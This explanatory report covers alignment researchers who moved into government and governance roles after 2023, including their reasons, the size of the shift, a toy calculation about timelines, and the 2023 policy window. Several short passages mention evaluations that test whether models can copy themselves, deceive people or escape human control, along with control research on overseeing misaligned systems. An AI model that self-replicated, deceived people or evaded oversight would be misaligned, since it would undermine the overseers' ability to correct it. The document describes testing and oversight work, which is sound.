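# Alignment researchers who moved into government and governance work after 2023

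## Who moved, and from what work to what work?

AI alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For most of the field's history, its researchers worked at AI companies, small nonprofits and universities, and had little to do with governments. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some alignment researchers began taking government jobs the following spring. The British government set up a taskforce in 2023 to test the most capable models, and the US government opened its own institute. Both hired people known for training language models. Other researchers went to ministries, legislators' offices, think tanks and campaign groups.

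In this report, a mover is someone who did technical safety research and then, from 2023 on, took a post in government or a governance organisation. Technical safety research includes alignment, but also interpretability (working out from a model's internal numbers how it arrives at its output), robustness (keeping a model's behaviour steady when someone tries to disrupt it) and testing models for dangerous behaviour. The definition excludes lawyers, civil servants and career policy staff, however much they know about AI, as well as graduates whose first job is in AI policy.

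### The research they came from

The earlier work of Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the best-known movers, gives a fair idea of what alignment researchers did up to 2022. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method works only to the extent that people can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving, who worked at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind, is best known for proposing "debate" to address this weakness. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the judge can pick the winner even on a question they could not have answered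 alone.

Alignment researchers worked at companies, nonprofits and universities. The companies had safety teams, such as the one Christiano ran and the Scalable Alignment Team that Irving led at DeepMind. The nonprofits included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago, Redwood Research, and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In the universities, Stuart Russell had opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and David Krueger led a group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge. Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". The companies offered more computing power and prestige, and before ChatGPT they also left room for research that wasn't aimed at a product. Jacob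 Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, says he was "relatively well-insulated" from its commercial side.

Much of the money, and many of the friendships, came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning and that took up AI risk early. US public funding agencies showed little interest in alignment research, so nonprofits turned to donors who worried about advanced AI and who very often had ties to the movement. The largest well-known donor among them is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. It has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The same circle of donors also funds the training programmes for young researchers.

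Governments had a small pool of people to hire from, and those people tended to know one another. In its first progress report, the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals among its partners. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was a testing group that began inside Paul Christiano's nonprofit. Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board months before he took a job with the US government. These connections don't show that every researcher who moved was an effective altruist, and official biographies don't settle the question because they list employers rather than philosophical views.

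### Governance, and the technical work that serves it

AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. In 2022 a governance researcher might have written about licensing, export controls or international agreements without ever training a model. Technical AI governance lies between that job and alignment, and consists of technical work that supports governance, such as designing tests that a regulator could rely on, finding ways to verify that a company follows a rule, or monitoring the computing power used in large training runs.

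Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, the largest training programme for technical safety researchers, distinguishes technical governance from policy and strategy work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. At MATS, technical governance covers compliance protocols, standards for tests, and questions such as how to make an AI "off switch" workable within a legal framework. Policy and strategy work involves more modelling and more effort to turn technical findings into something policymakers can act on. MATS also has a track for computing infrastructure, which includes tracking where chips go and what they run.

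Alignment researchers and technical governance researchers may have much the same skills. Both can write code and run experiments on a model. Alignment methods are for the people who train the model, while governance tests help outsiders decide whether to trust those people. The overlap in skills made it practical for people with no political background to move into government, since much of what governments wanted in 2023 was this testing.

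### The work they took up

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers gave the new body the job of testing new types of AI, so that the state understands what each model can do, and of doing fundamental safety research. The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

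The basic tool of both is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, set out four areas of testing for the British body:

- how far a model lowers the barriers to chemical, biological or cyber attacks
- what effect it has on individuals and on society
- whether it can act on its own in worrying ways, for instance by copying itself, deceiving people or creating more powerful models
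- how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence can include evaluation results. Kidd regards evaluations and safety cases as the points where technical research becomes something a policy proposal can contain.

Some researchers changed subject as well as employer. Christiano had spent years studying how to train models to do what people intend. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his new job was to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", with a focus on capabilities that matter for national security. Fixing any faults the tests find is left mostly to the company that built the model. Others stayed closer to their earlier work. The AI Security Institute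 now lists alignment among its research areas, alongside control, which means overseeing AI systems safely even if they are somewhat misaligned. Joseph Bloom heads the institute's work on model transparency, which includes interpretability. A civil servant in such a post may do much the same daily work as a researcher at a company.

The researchers moved to four kinds of organisation, of which safety institutes are the best documented. Some joined ministries, regulators and other public agencies that need someone who understands the models but do not run their own testing programmes. A few people with technical training joined legislative staffs, where they brief elected members and help draft bills. The rest went to think tanks and advocacy organisations, which study policy or press for it from outside government. These include RAND, a large American research organisation, and Evitable,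 the advocacy-minded group that Krueger has since founded.

### The documented cases

Six moves from the first year or so have dates and biographies in official announcements. Only half of them fit the definition without argument.

| Person | Earlier work | New post | Date | Fits the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral student and frontier AI researcher | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | April 2023 | Borderline |
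| David Krueger | Led a deep learning and alignment group, Cambridge | Work on the UK taskforce's research programme | Announced September 2023 | Yes |
| Yarin Gal | Led a machine learning group, Oxford | Research Director, UK taskforce | Announced September 2023 | Borderline |
| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's governance team | UK taskforce | Announced October 2023 | Borderline |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led the Scalable Alignment Team, Google DeepMind | Research Director, UK institute | Announced February 2024 | Yes |
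| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center; earlier led language model alignment at OpenAI | Head of AI Safety, US institute | 2024 | Yes |

Leung moved from a company to the state but stayed within governance, so strictly she does not count as a mover. She had led the governance team at OpenAI, and when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced her recruitment in its second progress report, it described her as an expert in safety protocols and the governance of frontier systems. Her case is the most likely to mislead because she came from OpenAI and was Chief Technology Officer of the AI Security Institute by May 2024, which looks like the career of an engineer who went into government.

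Gal is borderline for a different reason. He kept his associate professorship at Oxford when he became Research Director, so he did not leave research for government. The taskforce also introduced him as a leader in machine learning generally and made no particular claim about safety. Rajkumar did pause his doctorate to join the department, and when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, he found that Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher on a staff of roughly 1,500. The Frontier AI Taskforce did not specify whether Rajkumar's research was about safety.

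That qualification doesn't apply to Irving, who had led safety work at two of the leading companies. Other researchers respected him. Hogarth recalls that in July 2023, during the first round of hiring, a candidate told him that Hogarth might find some good people but doubted he would ever get someone like Irving.

Several people named in the same announcements do not meet the definition of an alignment researcher. Chris Summerfield, who became a research director at the British institute together with Irving, is a professor of cognitive neuroscience. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce announced in October 2023, is an expert in evaluating the social harms of AI models. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the five people the U.S. Department of Commerce named to the American institute's leadership. The others were a social anthropologist who had managed government research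 programmes, a political scientist, a specialist in international technology policy and an experienced federal administrator.

The table is certainly incomplete. In September 2023 the British team had researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The last three are safety organisations, so some of these unnamed recruits had probably moved from alignment research into government. Official announcements tend to name directors, and junior researchers who changed jobs at the same time are much harder to identify.

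### How large was the movement?

No available count measures how many alignment researchers moved into government or governance work. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives the equivalent of about 300 full-time workers in technical AI safety and about 100 in non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's recount in September 2025 gives roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. For the recount, the author listed the organisations known for AI safety work, estimated from their websites how many people at each one worked on it, and added up the results.

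On these figures, non-technical work grew fivefold while technical work doubled. The figures are totals for two dates and don't include where anyone worked before, so they can't show whether people moved from one to the other. Technical work also gained about 300 people in those three years, so new arrivals more than replaced any researchers who left for policy.

The recount's categories also treat similar moves differently. It lists 50 technical and 25 governance staff at the British institute, but puts all of the estimated 10 staff at the American institute under governance. Irving and Christiano, both alignment researchers, took senior posts at these institutes within months of each other. Irving's move from DeepMind to the British institute would leave him in the technical column, while Christiano's move to the American institute would shift him from technical to governance.

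People also disagree about who counts as part of the field. One reader of the 2022 estimate checked five people on the relevant page of the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge research institute, and found that one was already counted under a neighbouring centre and another did not seem to work on safety. After the recount, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10. Errors of that size matter little when measuring the growth of the whole field, but they matter a good deal when counting a few dozen people changing jobs.

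Still, the totals give a sense of scale. The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff. Even if a hundred of them had been safety researchers before they joined, which is implausible, they would equal about a sixth of the technical field as the recount measured it. The true share must be lower, because the institute also hired from general industry and academia. The companies' own safety teams are not large either. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough estimate, not a census, but it suggests why even a handful of departures could be felt.

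### Switchers and newcomers

Career data from training programmes look more promising, since they follow individuals. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks and had about 446 alumni by the time of Kidd's interview. In *Apply to MATS 9.0*, the programme's call for applicants, MATS claims that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and it names the British institute and RAND among their employers. In a later call, MATS repeats the percentage and reports having trained more than 500 researchers. But the 80% counts alumni at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the British civil service together, so it doesn't show how many moved from one part of the field to another.

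A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 has the same defect and some others. It drew 123 replies, a little over a quarter of the alumni, and MATS warns that the sample is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. In the breakdown by cohort, between 83% and 100% of respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation, and between 50% and 100% as working at a frontier company. The two categories overlap, since 94% of the latest cohort fall under one and 100% under the other. The breakdown has no column for government, although the survey recorded government as a type of employer.

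Even an exact count of MATS alumni in government would mix people who left alignment research with people whose first job was in government. Someone who joined a safety institute after four years on an alignment team gave up one career for another, and it makes sense to ask what research went undone as a result. A person who went straight from a fellowship to a first job at the same institute gave up much less and is not a mover, even if both run the same evaluations.

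Many of the newcomers never did technical research. Kidd points to separate programmes that train people for policy: fellowships at GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and RAND, and the Horizon Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in US policy. He gives these programmes as one reason governance has stayed at about a tenth of MATS's own programme for two years, give or take a few percentage points. Testing and interpretability each have more than a quarter. If technical researchers had been moving into policy in large numbers, MATS, as the biggest technical programme, might have shifted towards policy too. Its steady share is only weak evidence against such a move, because the balance depends mainly on how a committee of senior researchers and organisation heads rates prospective mentors, and the committee has tended to rate governance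 mentors relatively low.

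## Why did they leave technical research?

Few of the researchers who moved have published their reasons, but Geoffrey Irving has done so in some detail. He left Google DeepMind in December 2023, as he recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), and the following April he joined the British institute now called the AI Security Institute. That October the institute published his essay *Why I joined AISI* on its website. In it, Irving noted that people often asked about his move because they were considering a similar one, and he ended by inviting them to apply. The essay is therefore partly a job advertisement, and he wrote it when he already knew that he liked the work. Still, he gave a journalist much the same account that year, and parts of it don't flatter anyone.

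### Irving's argument

Irving expected many safety methods to work in principle, given enough time, but he worried that both theoretical and experimental work on controlling AI was progressing more slowly than AI itself. Every existing approach, he wrote, still had to reach some conceptual or empirical milestone before anyone could rely on it with confidence, and researchers had known about many of these problems for years. For debate, his own proposal, one milestone would be to establish when human judges can pick the right side.

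Irving responded to slow research progress by considering where more time might come from, though he could equally have responded by doing more research. He thought that most leaders and employees of AI companies meant well, and he blamed the market for the constant pressure to put speed ahead of caution. For example, two companies might both prefer that they each spend six more months testing a model, but if each expects the other to release at once, neither will wait. Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, *Geoffrey Irving*, quotes his conclusion after eight years in industry: "I need to work on coordination instead."

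A government can help by binding both companies to the same rule, or by exposing a danger so that waiting looks sensible to everyone. In 2024 the British institute could do only the second. Companies gave it access to new models under voluntary commitments, and Perrigo described compulsory powers as something the new British government might add. The goals in Irving's essay fit those limits. He wanted to inform governments about risks and improve society's ability to coordinate, and he did not claim that the institute could make anyone stop.

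David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who worked with the British taskforce, also called failed coordination the "fundamental underlying issue" in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He compared AI to climate change, where 40 or 50 years of scientific consensus have not produced effective joint action. Krueger was explaining where the danger comes from, not why he had taken on government work, but his view is consistent with that choice. It is also a reason to doubt that government work would succeed, because governments would have to do much better on AI than on climate, and probably in less time. Irving is more hopeful. In a 2026 interview that Tom Reed wrote up, he said the number of people who have to agree is not enormous, and listed the heads of the companies, potentially some people in China, and the leaders of a couple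 of countries.

Irving's reason for working on coordination himself, rather than leaving it to diplomats, was that technical people near policy were scarce. He wrote that all safety work lacked staff, but that technical work close to policy lacked them most, especially senior researchers. In mid-2023 the British technology department had only one frontier AI researcher, while DeepMind had a team under Irving, so one more senior researcher would change the department far more than the company, provided that officials listened.

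Irving talked to a lot of people before deciding, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He doesn't say who they were, so their agreement may reflect his circle more than the merits of the move. A story from his recruitment is better evidence. The institute already had people running evaluations, so he asked what he would do there. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. The institute seems to have lacked people who could decide what technical work a government should do, as well as people to do it.

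The shortage of technical researchers in government becomes a weaker reason to join as more of them do. The institute now has a large technical staff, so a competent researcher who joins fills a smaller gap than Irving did. Irving still thinks it is short of senior research leaders, and in *Reflections on AISI* he asks experienced research directors to come and do his job.

### Unease about the companies

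Irving also left because of how he felt about his work. Safety research at a company makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the obvious example, because a model that does what people want is also a better product. Irving had hoped the safety benefits outweighed the risks from faster progress, and he thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He called it "a personal relief" to do work he was confident was good overall.

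Others in the field judged the companies' safety work more harshly. When the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, a common answer was that it had supported the leading companies and so contributed to the race between them. Irving didn't go that far, and someone who accepts his view of the arguments could reasonably stay at a company.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail, was also unhappy at DeepMind, but he went to another company. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he complained that the approval process for publishing papers had become so difficult that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. He did not object to working at a frontier developer as such. He considered Anthropic, a new security nonprofit and a university post, but did not list government. He chose Anthropic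 because he could influence the most capable models there before release, thought he was better at technical work than at advising, and could leave after two months without harming anyone else.

### Other accounts

In an essay of November 2022, before most of the moves took place, Thomas Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged alignment researchers to consider "buying time", meaning work that delays dangerous AI or makes companies more careful. They wrote mainly about persuading people at AI companies and admitted they had thought less about government. By August 2023, however, Larsen was running the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington. One of its recruitment notices describes him as a former technical AI safety researcher.

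Larsen wanted much stronger state intervention than Irving did. The Center for AI Policy proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI, monitor the hardware and have emergency powers to shut down development. Its staff believed governments would probably have to prevent unsafe development for several years, and they hoped to pass legislation in "this policy window", while politics was unusually open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reached a similar view and said in 2024 that it now put policy and communications ahead of alignment research.

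Joseph Bloom, who did independent interpretability research before he joined the British institute, makes a case that relies less on politicians. He argues that if political will is high, it matters a great deal that governments know which rules would work. If it is low, the institute can still show that a company's safeguards fail or point out flaws in its safety arguments, "making the good path easier". He also likes the institute's incentives, because staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, and many senior people could be working at a frontier developer and so have little reason to please one. He concedes that some junior colleagues may hope for such a job later. Bloom wrote this while hiring for his team, and he was defending the work in general rather than recalling why he took it.

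None of these people gives pay as a reason for moving. Bloom's remark about senior staff suggests that some turned down better-paid work, though he mentions no salaries. Irving says only that the food is "acceptable" and that there are more important things than free lunch, and mentions no other perks. Larsen's organisation could offer little security, since it told applicants that it was short of funds and didn't know how many people it could hire. Family seems to have mattered more, at least to Irving. He spent part of the time between the two jobs travelling with his family, and he gives family reasons for leaving the institute in 2026 to return to the San Francisco Bay Area.

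### The argument from short timelines

People often cite short timelines, the belief that AI will soon match or exceed humans at most important work, as a reason to prefer policy to research. New research ideas can take years to become usable methods, and the effort is wasted if powerful AI arrives first, whereas a test or a rule might be in place sooner.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how policy work gains an advantage relative to research when less time remains before AI becomes too powerful for anyone to correct mistakes. Suppose research takes 6 years to produce something useful, policy takes 2, and every year of benefit before that deadline counts equally. If the deadline is 20 years away, research yields 14 years of benefit and policy yields 18. If it is 7 years away, research yields 1 and policy yields 5.

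Policy allows four more years of useful work than research, whether 20 years remain (18 against 14) or 7 (5 against 1). The timeline matters because it changes the ratio between them. If a researcher's work is worth twice as much per year in research as in policy, research is the better choice with 20 years left, by 28 to 18, but policy is better with 7 years left, by 5 to 2. Short timelines can therefore move someone into policy even if they are clearly better at research.

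The calculation so far assumes that policies last, but a new government may repeal a law, close an institute or change its purpose. The table therefore multiplies policy's yield by the chance that the policy survives, set here at 0.2. The last column gives the survival chance at which research and policy would tie, (T − 6) / (T − 2). The table includes T = 8 and T = 24 as well as T = 7 and T = 20 because two well-known forecasts in 2023 had medians of 2031 and 2047.

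| Years to the deadline (T) | Research | Policy, if it lasts | Policy, with a 0.2 chance of lasting | Chance at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 14 | 18 | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 18 | 22 | 4.4 | 0.82 |

At 0.2, policy and research tie when T = 7, and research wins easily when T = 20. Someone with long timelines should move only if they expect the policy to last, while someone with short timelines can accept a lot of political risk. The discount is rather crude, since a policy repealed after three years has done three years of good. Research carries a similar risk, because a company may decline to use a method that works.

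The formula gives the highest value to whichever work produces benefits soonest, whether or not it is in government. If testing safeguards on a company's next model takes one year to produce benefits, it yields 6 years of benefit when T = 7, compared with 5 for policy work. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate yields none. Carlini chose Anthropic mainly because he could have the most near-term impact at a company that trains large models. A researcher who fears that time is short could use the same reasoning to justify joining a frontier developer.

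Policy may also be able to move the deadline, an advantage the table leaves out. If a policy delays dangerous AI by a year, T rises from 7 to 8 and the yield of research doubles from 1 to 2. When T = 20, the same delay raises the yield only from 14 to 15, which hardly justifies a career. Larsen and colleagues made a similar argument, pointing out that a delay gives every alignment researcher extra time at once. With about 300 technical researchers in 2022, a one-day delay would have added 300 days of research, more than a year of one person's work.

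Larsen and his co-authors roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time was equivalent to 1.5 to 5 hours of research. They were already revising the estimate when they published it, and it depends on whether outsiders can slow AI at all, which they thought likely but could not show. They also argued that a year gained just before the deadline would be worth most, because the field would be larger and would understand the problem better. Researchers might also have AI assistants by then, which could plausibly make a year of work 5 to 10 times as valuable as one in 2022. On this view, the most useful policy is one that can halt a company when a test reveals dangerous behaviour, and a general slowdown today is worth less.

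### How much time did they expect to have?

The researchers who moved rarely said when they expected the dangers that worried them. Irving's 2024 essay gives no dates, although his argument depends on powerful AI arriving before safety research is ready. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues expected AGI, or AI as capable as humans in general, in 5 to 15 years. That range is too wide to show whether research or policy is the better choice. If AGI takes 5 years (T = 5 in the toy calculation), research yields nothing, and even fragile policy is better. If it takes 15, research yields 9, while policy with a 0.2 chance of surviving yields 2.6.

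In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to having superhuman AI systems out of control in less than a month. If he is right, governments need to build the capacity to respond before there is a clear emergency, and anyone who wants to help them has to start early.

Forecasts at the time varied widely. The interviewer, who defined human-level AI as a system able to do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person, cites three medians for that kind of prediction: 2047 in a survey of 1,714 respondents by AI Impacts, a research group; 2031 among 154 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus; and 2032 among 313 on the prediction market Manifold. In 2023, a researcher who trusted the survey would have expected to have about 24 years to work with, and one who trusted the forecasting sites eight or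 nine. In the toy calculation, policy would need an 82% chance of lasting to match research with about 24 years left, but only 33% with eight. Two people who disagreed only about timelines could therefore make opposite career choices.

In March 2025, Carlini did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two to three years, but he said his error bars were large. If it looked possible after a year at Anthropic, he would probably reconsider the whole decision.

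According to Reed, Irving expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in roughly two to three years, and thinks governments should slow the race now. He gave no date in 2024, so it is unclear how far his view has moved. But his career has not followed the simple argument. With T = 3, the toy calculation gives research zero years and policy one, yet he is leaving government to start a nonprofit for alignment research. Family reasons explain his return to California but not his choice of alignment. He evidently thinks some alignment research can produce useful results in much less than six years.

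### Objections

The most common objection is that politics wastes technical people's skills. *Building technology to drive AI governance* argues that when they enter politics, they give up technical work, their main comparative advantage, to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field. It proposes that they instead build technology that changes AI developers' incentives from outside. It doesn't consider technical research inside companies a substitute, because commercial pressure and the AI race ultimately determine what a company's leaders do with that research.

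Larsen and colleagues replied that a small number of people produce most of the value in alignment research, with the best perhaps 50 to 100 times as productive as the median researcher. The median researcher would therefore do more good by buying time for the best ones, who should stay where they are. This is a decent case for an average researcher to move, but a poor one for Irving or Christiano, who were among the most accomplished people in the field. Irving's argument from scarcity also supports more researchers moving, but it favors senior ones, because he thought that policy was particularly short of them.

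Whether the best researchers should take a government job depends on what it requires. If the job consists of explaining known results to officials, a competent researcher of average originality can do it, and sending the best would be a waste. Irving's whiteboard list suggests that his job was different. He spent most of his time in 2024 on safety cases for loss of control, working out what arguments could show that an AI system would stay under human control. His example does little to support the claim that technical people in general should go into politics, because he was still doing technical work for a different audience.

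The same distinction matters to the fear of losing technical skill. AI research moves quickly, and someone who spends two years writing briefings may find it hard to return. Irving expected to set aside technical safety research when he left DeepMind, a view he now calls a "bad take", and he is going straight from the institute to founding a research organisation. Yarin Gal reduced the risk by keeping his post at Oxford while he worked for the taskforce. Neither man's experience is much comfort to a researcher who becomes a campaigner or a legislative adviser. Larsen's job was to turn ideas into legislative text and argue for it in Washington, and anyone doing that full time probably couldn't keep up with experiments.

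If everyone found the argument convincing, nobody would be left to do alignment research, and the extra time would be worth nothing to alignment. Irving acknowledged that it would be bad if all technical safety people worked near policy. Larsen and his co-authors thought about 80% of researchers were then working directly on alignment, and recommended an even split between alignment and buying time. In a field of 300, that meant moving roughly 90 people. They saw little danger of too many people moving, because the field's culture favoured technical work so heavily. Some experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* agreed that the movement had historically ignored policy as a route to safety.

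Non-technical work has since grown much faster than technical work, so a researcher who moves today can't assume that policy is as neglected as it was when Larsen and Irving made their arguments.

In a comment on the essay by Larsen and colleagues, a reader who posts as habryka objected more to what politics would do to the people moving than to how many moved. He predicted that a community devoted to advocacy would be tempted to exaggerate or lie for influence, and would soon think less clearly about AI. He added that telling people how powerful AI will become often makes them want to build it, and that vague concern about safety can produce bad rules. He still counted buying time among the best uses of his own time, but he wanted a few capable people to do it and was terrified of ten thousand attempting it at once. Another reader shared his worry about inexperienced people rushing in, but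 replied that the field could not ignore policy.

Habryka's warning applies most directly to campaigners, whose success depends on winning people over. Staff at a testing institute are under different pressures. Bloom says his managers push for very high-quality work, probably because a false claim could be exposed later and embarrass the institute. He thinks the pressures to overstate and understate risks roughly cancel out there. That is a convenient belief for an employee, but he has invited critics to argue against it.

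## Was 2023 a policy window, and what became of it?

The staff of the Center for AI Policy hoped to pass legislation in "this policy window". The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied why some subjects reach the US federal government's agenda while officials ignore others that are just as serious.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon described three largely independent streams that run through government. In the problem stream, journalists, officials and the public come to see a condition as a problem the state should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and argue over their feasibility and cost, and they may have a proposal ready years before anyone wants it. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the balance of power between factions, which determine what leaders are willing to do.

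A policy window opens when the streams meet, so that people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and the politics allow action. Kingdon thought such windows were rare and brief. Somebody, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, also has to connect the streams, usually by presenting a proposal they already favour as the answer to a current problem. His theory covers only how a subject reaches the agenda. The government may then pass no law, or pass one that its successor repeals.

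AI was on the policy agenda before ChatGPT. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* applied Kingdon's framework to 63 US government strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. The year 2023 added a great deal of public attention and a much more alarming problem.

### How the streams met in 2023

ChatGPT showed millions of people how far AI had come. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and company executives signed it, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on comparing AI policies, calls it perhaps the most striking statement on the subject. Also in May, OpenAI's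 chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate committee for regulation, and, according to the magazine Verdict, G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima called for "guardrails" on advanced AI.

Researchers already had a proposal to test models for dangerous abilities. When the Frontier AI Taskforce took on ARC Evals as a partner, it noted that the group had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to check, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt. A second proposal, licensing, required legislation.

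Politics moved fastest in Britain. On 29 March the government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" framework and left AI to existing regulators. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* assesses this approach in detail. On 1 and 2 November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. CEPA, a think tank, listed its two themes as misuse, such as biological warfare or hacking, and loss of control over AI that spreads by itself. Alignment researchers had worked on loss of control for years, with little interest from any head of government.

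Two days before the summit, US President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023). It required companies to share safety test results with the government, though much of his approach still relied on voluntary commitments.

Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, wrote in September 2023 that with the summit approaching, "this is a critical moment to influence AI Safety". He was recruiting at the time, so he had good reason to make the moment sound urgent. He wanted researchers inside government who could test the most capable models, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework", and he thought the taskforce's tests would help set a global standard. He didn't promise a law. The Center for AI Policy did want one, to set up its proposed licensing authority, and the two goals fared differently.

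Outside observers expected less. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that neither the summit nor the new institute would produce an international regulatory framework, but said they could be important first steps. The Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, reported criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". After the summit, the British Foreign Policy Group's *The AI Safety Summit* noted that the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement governments signed there, omitted threats from existing uses of AI, a gap trade unions had also complained about.

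Wiaterek, in *New Global Governance Window*, drew on Kingdon to argue that poorer countries should use the window to claim a place in talks that rich ones dominated. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, used the same theory. They treated ChatGPT as a focusing event, one that suddenly draws attention to a subject, and argued that it further concentrated power in the largest technology companies. If they are right, ChatGPT gave safety advocates a hearing but also strengthened the firms best placed to resist them.

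### A verdict from 2024

By the end of 2024 some people sympathetic to AI safety thought their side had misused the opportunity. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, wrote that policy organisations "saw a policy window opening" after ChatGPT and worked hard to use it, but that the window was too small for their ambitions. California's SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, had failed. Biden's order was in danger. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but doing so had used up a lot of political goodwill. Only Britain's commitments from 2023 looked fairly secure after a change of government.

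Leicht blamed the timing. Most of the feared abilities did not exist yet, so a law would have imposed paperwork immediately with no visible protection in return. To get such laws passed, advocates had to describe the dangers vividly, and busy politicians remembered the warnings better than the caveats. In his example, some decision-makers came to see the risk of AI helping people make pathogens as more urgent than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when later studies found that current models added little to the risk.

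SB 1047 also gained an awkward ally in an actors' union, whose endorsement made it easier to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI down to protect jobs. Critics in open-source academia and smaller companies were well organised and kept opposing the bill even after its sponsors made real concessions. Leicht expected these critics to regroup immediately the next time, since they now knew one another and which attacks worked.

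Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on the AI safety institutes, which had met little opposition and could build expertise and credibility for the next policy window. His argument assumes that there will be another window. He admits that it is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly and without warning, and that anyone who saw 2023 as the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. He and the Center for AI Policy therefore disagree about how AI will develop as well as about political tactics.

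### 2025: from safety to innovation and security

President Trump repealed Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025. Three days later he signed another. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the new order commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and revokes policies that stood in the way of innovation.

The French hosts of the next summit, held in Paris that February, called it the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. The administration evidently thought the speech important, because its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, cites it immediately after the January order. The plan starts from the idea that America is in a race it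 must win.

Both governments also took "safety" out of their institutes' names that year, but with different priorities. Britain replaced it with "security", which kept officials focused on severe risks, especially those that concern the security services. In the United States, where the new name referred to "standards and innovation", the administration presented safety rules mainly as a burden on companies competing with China.

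### 2026: Mythos and the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected customers, because the model could beat human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten days later the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). This was a marked change from February, when Trump had tried to stop every federal agency from using the company's products after a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

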